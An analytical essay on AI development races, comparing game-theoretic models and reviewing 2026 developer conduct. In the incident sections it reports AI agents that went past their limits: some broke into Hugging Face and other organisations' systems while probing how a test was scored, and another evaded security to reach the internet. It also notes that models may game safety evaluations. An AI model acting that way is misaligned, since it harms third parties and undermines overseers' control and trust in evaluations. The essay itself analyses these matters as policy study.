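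| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a company does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones. Being safe becomes the better choice above a maximum risk of about 51% if the rival is safe, and about 92% if the rival is unsafe. Between those levels, as at 60% and 90%, a company does better by matching its rival, so its choice might depend only on what it expects the rival to do.

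Safety is more fragile than the table suggests, because a company can gain from a single unsafe move. Against a rival that always plays Safe, that move puts the company half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the move carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises the company's expected score from 59 points to 110.4 × 0.9 = 99.4. A safe company can therefore protect itself only by responding to its rival's moves.

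A secure lead gives a company more to lose. If it is certain to win a nine-round race, one more unsafe move gains it 1.4 points but raises its chance of losing a total of about 110 points by a ninth of the maximum risk. The expected loss is 1.2 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 7.3 at 60% and 11 at 90%, so at the two higher levels it should clearly play Safe. A company that is behind faces this loss only if it catches up, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

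That asymmetry arises because only the winner can suffer a setback. At 90%, a company facing a rival that always plays Unsafe would do best to play Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine and finish just behind. It would keep 16.6 points, compared with the 6.8 it could expect from a tie. This rule makes the game a poor model of catastrophe, because nobody could avoid a loss of control over AI by coming second.

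### What people did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play this game, and assigned each pair one of the three maximum risks. The data supported neither of their two preregistered hypotheses. People did not play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants, from 172 pairs, made from the second round onwards. The strongest pattern was imitation. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a participant's odds of playing it next were 83% to 90% higher, depending on the statistical model. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

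Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). The pattern also seems to reverse for participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. If their opponent had chosen Safe, adding the relevant coefficients gives a 19% increase in the odds for each step of lead. The effect is therefore weaker and more conditional than the paper's title implies.

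Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure instead of relying only on individual risk. The experiment can't show that competition itself makes people unsafe, because everyone competed under the same rules and no group developed AI alone. Positions also weren't assigned at random. People fall behind in this game by playing Safe more than their opponents, so those who are behind may differ from the leaders in other ways. The finding about imitation is better supported, and it fits the game's payoffs, which make safety worth choosing mainly when the other side chooses it too.

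The same paper also models which strategies would spread if players adopted whichever one earned the most. At 10%, the strategy that spreads is always playing Unsafe. At 60%, it is starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90%, it is starting with Safe and then copying the opponent. The model matches the overall pattern in the data, but the best fit requires a lot of random behaviour, so it explains individual choices poorly.

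Pham and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. The models did not share a common strategy. Some with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to risk, to the opponent and to their own position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. A model could state the rules correctly and still lose track of the score or miscalculate expected payoffs. Relabeling the options without changing the rules could also change a model's choices. The findings, which the researchers describe as exploratory, are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

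### When would a leader slow down?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in response to Amodei's call for pacing, models two companies that continuously choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as that company moves further past the threshold.

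Until then, each company earns profits at the rate:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Since β is smaller than α, companies can gain from advancing together, but each also gains from being ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, the follower still goes at full speed, but the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the companies are level and the threshold has reached them, both advance at speed g and face no risk.

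The effective risk determines which pattern is an equilibrium. It is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold its actual value. Pacing is an equilibrium only if this risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing only if it is at most (1 − g)α. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, from the paper's examples.

| Equilibrium | Effective risk if g = 0.5 | Effective risk if g = 0.9 |
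|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing, but not racing | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

If the risk is low, the extra profit from racing outweighs it, so companies would not keep a promise to pace themselves. If the risk is high, a company does better by slowing down even when its rival won't. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because companies lose less speed by staying safe.

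In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective risk is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival will race forever, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it races at once, they are worth 0.3448, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

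A larger lead can make this leader less willing to slow down. Suppose it stands exactly at the safety threshold and the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.9. The model's formulas then give:

value of slowing down = 0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6 × lead)

The value of racing is 0.345 at any lead, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the lead is below about 0.29, where a lead is measured by the time needed to gain it at full speed. A leader that is barely ahead gives up little by letting its rival catch up, but one far ahead would give up a profitable advantage over a long period. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the reverse in a model where a lead has no value except as a way of winning.

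Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a company's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, after a lag L. A company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can respond. If the risk is in the middle range and never rises above (1 − g)α, pacing is possible only when the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61, again in units of time at full speed. Pacing is possible at any lag if the risk is high enough, and impossible even with no lag if the risk is too low.

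Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access to a developer and could report on its models before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues' earlier finding that information is dangerous doesn't really contradict this, because it concerns a single race, in which a rival can use information to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In a continuing race, the rival can also use it to notice cheating and respond, which makes cheating less attractive.

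The model leaves out much of what developers decide. Its companies can slow down, but they can't fund safety research, which advances at the same speed whatever they do. The model also assumes that the companies agree on how dangerous AI is. If one real company thought the risk was below a cutoff and another thought it was above, they would have trouble pacing even with perfect information about each other's AI models.

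### What makes companies race?

A company may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because its rivals would bear part of the damage from any disaster it caused. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these motives. The model covers a period of recursive self-improvement, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

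At full speed, half of each company's compute goes to capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule made all three companies devote the same share of compute to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

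Gan explains the difference by asking how much safety an extra month must buy before a company accepts the delay. Safety here means a reduction in cumulative hazard, the total risk added up over the period. For N companies:

required reduction = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The discount rate r, 0.25% a month, is how much less future profits are worth for each month they are delayed. Under a common rule, a month's delay only has to cut the hazard by that much to be worthwhile. The next term, 0.5%, arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The last term, 7.5%, comes from the contest for a commercial prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A racing company therefore refuses a month's delay unless the delay cuts the hazard by about 8.3%, about 33 times what the common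 rule requires.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, because each company's disregard for harm to others increases the effect of every private reason to go fast, including the prize.

| Contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
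| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so, which means the contest term accounts for whatever the other terms could not. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. The result that neither motive alone would make companies race this fast is more reliable than any single percentage.

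In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. If only one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Extra safety work also lowers the risk, but companies partly offset it by speeding up. When every company raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the research share rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

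The ideal common rule leaves just 0.06% of compute for capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%. Publishing all capability research in full and immediately would slow companies as much as the ideal rule, because nobody could get ahead. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the research too.

The companies in Gan's model also start level, so the paper doesn't show what a leader would do, but its formula for the prize allows a rough estimate. Among three level companies, the contest makes each month saved worth 2.5% of a company's expected payoff. The figure falls to 2.1% for a company a year ahead of two level rivals and to about 0.6% for one three years ahead. A one-year lead therefore weakens the incentive to hurry by only about a sixth.

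### Can the size of the disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model that first appeared in December 2025, argues that it can't. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and creates value V. The follower's share of that value is S, which Tan expects to be close to zero, and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each player D. The payoffs are:

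leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. With a cost of 10 (I), a 50% chance of safety (π) and no share for the follower (S = 0), each player would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 20. But if D is 100, leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 120. When V is between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy something they expect to lose from. Raising D to 1,000 extends the top of this region to 1,020 but does not deter either player, because the threshold for preferring to lead is still 20.

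Sharing the prize would help, because if the follower receives half, deploying first isn't worthwhile at any value of V. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explores a similar remedy in which developers commit to sharing exceptional profits. Tan also proposes making the player who deploys unsafe AI legally liable for the damage. Liability could deter a company, but no court could enforce it after an existential disaster.

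Concern about safety can speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, deploying first becomes more attractive by D × (own probability of safety − rival's), where D is the harm from a disaster. If D is 100 and the player puts its own probability at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the added benefit is 10, enough to cancel the cost of deployment. Supporters of a democratic lead often reason this way about China. They could be right about the probabilities, but if each player believes its own AI is safer, both will hurry to deploy.

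Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys something just as dangerous. Waiting then saves nobody. A real lead undermines this assumption, because a rival that is a year behind can't deploy today. In the same model, the chance of safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research:

π = 1 − exp(−λ × time)

If λ were 0.5 a year, a second year of research would raise that chance from 39% to 63%. A leader that used its advantage this way would have good reason to fear a large D.

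*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is best whatever the rival does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a player can't treat their behaviour as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh support this objection for moderate and high risks but not for low ones, where each company would race even if its rival promised to pace.

### Competition that rewards safety

In all these models, competition puts pressure on safety because customers and prizes go to whoever is faster or more capable. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market where companies lose business after accidents. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such errors by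 paying for more safety training.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, a gain to the agency but partly a loss to its rivals. For m firms whose products are substitutes to a degree γ between 0 and 1, the ratio of the private benefit from lower costs to the benefit for the industry is:

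(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

With three firms and γ = 0.5, the private benefit is 67% larger. This is how a race to the top works, and it relies on the same desire to take business from rivals that makes Gan's companies hurry.

It works less well for the company that builds the AI model. The developer may spend too little on safety, since that spending benefits all its customers but it collects only part of the benefit in fees. Stronger competition between the agencies can also reduce total safety spending by cutting the profits that pay for it. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk and includes only one developer, so it can't show that competition between frontier developers makes them safer. It does suggest that they will compete on safety where customers can see failures, such as a chatbot being rude, and switch providers. A developer would not lose customers over a model's hidden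 tendency to escape human control until someone discovered it.

### When does a larger lead make the leader safer?

The table sets out the main assumptions and what they imply for a leader.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result | Effect of a larger lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One race for one prize; everyone suffers from a disaster | More rivals, enmity and information raise the risk | More safety, until the lead equals enmity |
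| Fernández Domingos and Han | Repeated choices; only a winner can suffer a setback | Safety depends on the rival unless the maximum risk is low | More safety at high risk, little change at low risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies; profits grow with the lead; slowing down reduces the risk | Racing at low risk, pacing at high risk, either in between | Can make the leader less willing to slow down at moderate risk |
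| Gan | Level companies, each with one fixed research share | A prize and shared danger together cause very fast racing | Slightly less reason to hurry, by the prize formula |
| Tan | If one player waits, the other deploys | The size of the disaster deters nobody | Not modelled, but a real lead would weaken the main assumption |
| Tsoy | Customers' costs rise with minor accidents; one developer | Competing customers invest more, the developer perhaps too little | Not modelled |

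The most important assumption is how much the lead is worth to the company that has it. If the lead matters only for winning, the company can use any time it doesn't need for winning to work on safety, and lose nothing. But if each additional month ahead brings more revenue or military power, slowing down for safety means giving some of that up. Advocates of a democratic lead usually say that being ahead is itself useful for deterrence, bargaining and exports. The more they are right, the less willing a leader will be to give up part of its lead for safety.

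A leader must also believe that its own restraint reduces the danger. Restraint does so when the most advanced model is the main source of risk and rivals are too far behind to replace it, but not in Tan's model, where the rival is ready to deploy. The leader's view of the risk also matters, because in the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who face a low risk gain little or nothing from being careful.

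All six models take the starting positions as given, so they leave out any safety that a company might sacrifice to get ahead, which was Tegmark's objection. A developer's lead in these models is measured against its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of every Chinese company but level with another American one. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, its lead is zero, so its level of safety is zero too.

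## What have companies done about safety under competition?

American developers have not cut safety to nothing, although they are often level with one another and the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that level competitors will do so. They have weakened some written commitments and blamed competition for it. In 2026 they also stopped training runs, held back models and let in outside evaluators, mostly after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. That delay, of about six weeks, is a better test of what a company will give up without such an incident.

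### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version added a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

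The reasoning holds in the narrow case where anyone can already use a rival's model to make a weapon, since OpenAI would then prevent little harm by withholding a similar one. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether its conditions were met, possibly while losing customers to that rival. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. If every developer has such a clause, one careless release could lead developers across the industry to loosen their safeguards.

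The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to check new models for dangers from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which could be true, since a shorter test does not necessarily cover less. The report is still evidence that OpenAI gave testers less time to find unexpected problems.

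Anthropic changed its own framework more fundamentally in February 2026. In October 2024 it had restated its commitment not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new policy dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

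Unlike the old promise, which would have restrained Anthropic most when competition was fierce, the new one restrains it only when competition is weak. Weak competition may be rare. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In Anthropic's defence, a promise it expected to break would have misled the public. The new policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, which give outsiders something specific to check.

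### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

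OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

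OpenAI paused work again in September, after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that this time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which the company said hurt it competitively. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

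These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop while its rivals continue, but not that it would stop for every danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had selfish reasons to stop, because an agent that breaks into another company exposes its developer to lawsuits and could break into the developer's own systems next. A company has much less reason to stop for a danger that appears only years later or that mainly harms other people.

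Competition may also have contributed to the incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on those allegations. If they are true, competitive pressure helped cause the incidents that made the later pauses necessary, so the pauses are weak evidence that competition does not reduce safety.

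### Outside evaluators with a desk

On 12 September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

The companies then bargained over what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an October Reuters report that both had sought significant control because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic already had such control over some earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or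 remove any passage, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic gave up the veto for METR on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which the table compares with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
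|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Period | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone would notice |
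| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme falls further short of its promise. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could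 discourage the employees who most need to speak privately. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge.

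### What the evaluators could tell the public

Access has already produced some useful findings. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in work that began before the September pledge and was separate from it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Anthropic soon said that it had.

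But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

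Here competition directly limited what the public could learn about a risk. McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, since a published method for speeding up AI research would probably spread. But a company that cared only about its lead would have removed the same passages, so readers can't tell which reason was decisive.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well only because it learned in training to pass the test. Even an evaluator with complete access could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without knowing whether they worked.

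Evaluators' independence is also a concern. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects that evaluators without such legal backing will either come to depend on the industry's money or leave for much better-paid jobs inside it. Anthropic agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in a developer they assess. That rule addresses one conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and neither has to invite them back.

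### Can one company pull the others up?

Embedded evaluation looks like an example of the race to the top, in which developers copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers or public trust. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that any company can adopt safety techniques a rival has published.

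The mechanism is plausible because few people can build frontier models, and companies compete hard to hire them. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and candidates have a reason to tell a new employer what it likes to hear. Mowshowitz worries that rivals could get a false impression of how much a practice matters to recruits. Better evidence would be an improvement in a rival's hiring after it adopted a practice, or a rival's statement that recruitment was a reason for the change.

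The evaluator case is ambiguous too. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, which fits the theory, but then delivered something weaker. It had also let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack before Anthropic made its promise, so it might have given more outsiders access anyway.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic has to compete on capability to lead on safety, and so draws other companies into both contests. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate for AI that surpasses people. Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that a leading company has more influence over the others, but adds in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still have some.

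That footnote weakens the case for trying to lead. A company in second place might set nearly as good an example while putting less pressure on others to hurry. Amodei would have to show that being first adds enough influence on safety to outweigh the acceleration. METR's findings give some idea of that acceleration, since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed during the year it began calling for a slowdown.

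Independent ratings don't suggest that developers have converged on good practice. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta scored about half as high as Anthropic, and xAI about a quarter as high. Whatever influence the best companies have had on the rest, Meta and xAI were still far behind five years after Anthropic's founding. A single set of grades can't show whether both would have scored even lower without Anthropic's example. The index also predates the summer's incidents and any response to them from companies.

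### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's second essay on pacing announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

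*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports other changes at Anthropic. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

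Six weeks is small beside the acceleration that METR measured. Suppose Anthropic stopped improving its models altogether for six weeks and spent the rest of the year progressing at the new rate:

progress in a year = 1.9 × (52 − 6) ≈ 87 weeks of progress at the earlier pace

Without the delay, the figure would be 99 weeks. Anthropic would therefore still advance much faster than it did before October 2025. The calculation also overstates the effect, because a delay to pretraining doesn't stop researchers from improving the models they already have.

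The other measure concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors with less and less human work. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may grow longer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares such a pause to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

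Anthropic's recent pace suggests how much the wait would slow it down. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, about six weeks apart. At that pace, researchers would have to use the previous model instead of the newest one about a third of the time. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and about twice as productive as Claude Mythos 5 had. These are guesses, but even if they are right, research would continue during the wait at a slower pace.

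Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, and to let a qualified agency extend it. With a new model every six weeks, that wait would leave each model one or two generations out of date before anyone could use it to build others, so AI research would always depend on models people had studied for months.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the longer wait is too short, according to Common Dreams.

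Anthropic will wait two weeks while its rivals can continue, and says it would accept two to three months if the law bound everyone. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that Amodei admits the voluntary wait is much shorter than the one he proposes for the law. Competition is the most obvious reason for the difference, which fits the formal models in which companies would slow down together but not alone.

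However, a company risks little by supporting a law until it has a chance of passing. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the company has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Amodei has now promised to make a law based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

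The November delay goes further than Anthropic's February policy seems to require. American rivals were close behind, no law required the delay, and Anthropic reported no incident. This counts against the prediction that a company without a clear lead will give up nothing for safety. But a voluntary delay offers less assurance than the pledge Anthropic dropped, because Amodei can cancel it at any time.

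### What the other developers did that month

In September, Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Google kept up a rapid pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Anthropic announced its delay.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published one by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each step. They wanted common industry standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Unlike Amodei, they gave the government no specific role, according to Diario TI. OpenAI also published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei welcomed this as a step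 towards a common measure of capability, which any agreement to slow down would need. By then OpenAI was working with GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had shelved, and had put the new model in its high category for self-improvement.

xAI, which now also goes by the name SpaceXAI, had supported Amodei's call in September too. Meta had delayed one of its Muse models around that time, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns. He suggested, though, that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Both companies signed the White House Accord, but it sets no limit on speed.

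Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, so it is too early to say whether its rivals will follow. If the race to the top works, at least one of them should adopt a waiting period or postpone a training run without having had an incident of its own.

### Was competition the cause?

Competition explains the weaker commitments better than the stronger ones. OpenAI mentioned competitors in its 2025 clause, and Kaplan cited them as a reason for Anthropic's 2026 change. The summer pauses are explained more directly by the incidents that preceded them. Competition affected those pauses mainly by giving companies more to lose by pausing.

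Several things led the companies to invite outside evaluators. Anthropic made its offer after two months of revelations about its own agents and OpenAI's. The Accord then committed both companies to independent assessments, and OpenAI announced its programme in the same week that California sued it. A company in that position would have reason to invite evaluators even if it had no competitors.

In November, just after Democrats won the midterm elections, Anthropic also faced pressure from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Voluntary restraint could make such a ban seem unnecessary, even if companies also have other reasons for restraint. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, warn that Amodei's plan could give dangerous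 development a "stamp of approval".

Anthropic's public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Karpf had remarked in September that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to delay the sale. Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after the sale, so the announcement can't have helped to sell those shares, but the money made a delay easier to afford. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors clearly did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

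Staff pressure is the hardest influence to separate from the others. Employees across the industry have warned publicly that their newest models may become uncontrollable, and companies need those employees. Amodei's argument for a race to the top relies on the same pressure, so competition for staff could improve safety while competition for customers weakens it. Data on why employees leave would help show how strong each effect is, but companies don't publish it.

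### The missing figures on safety spending

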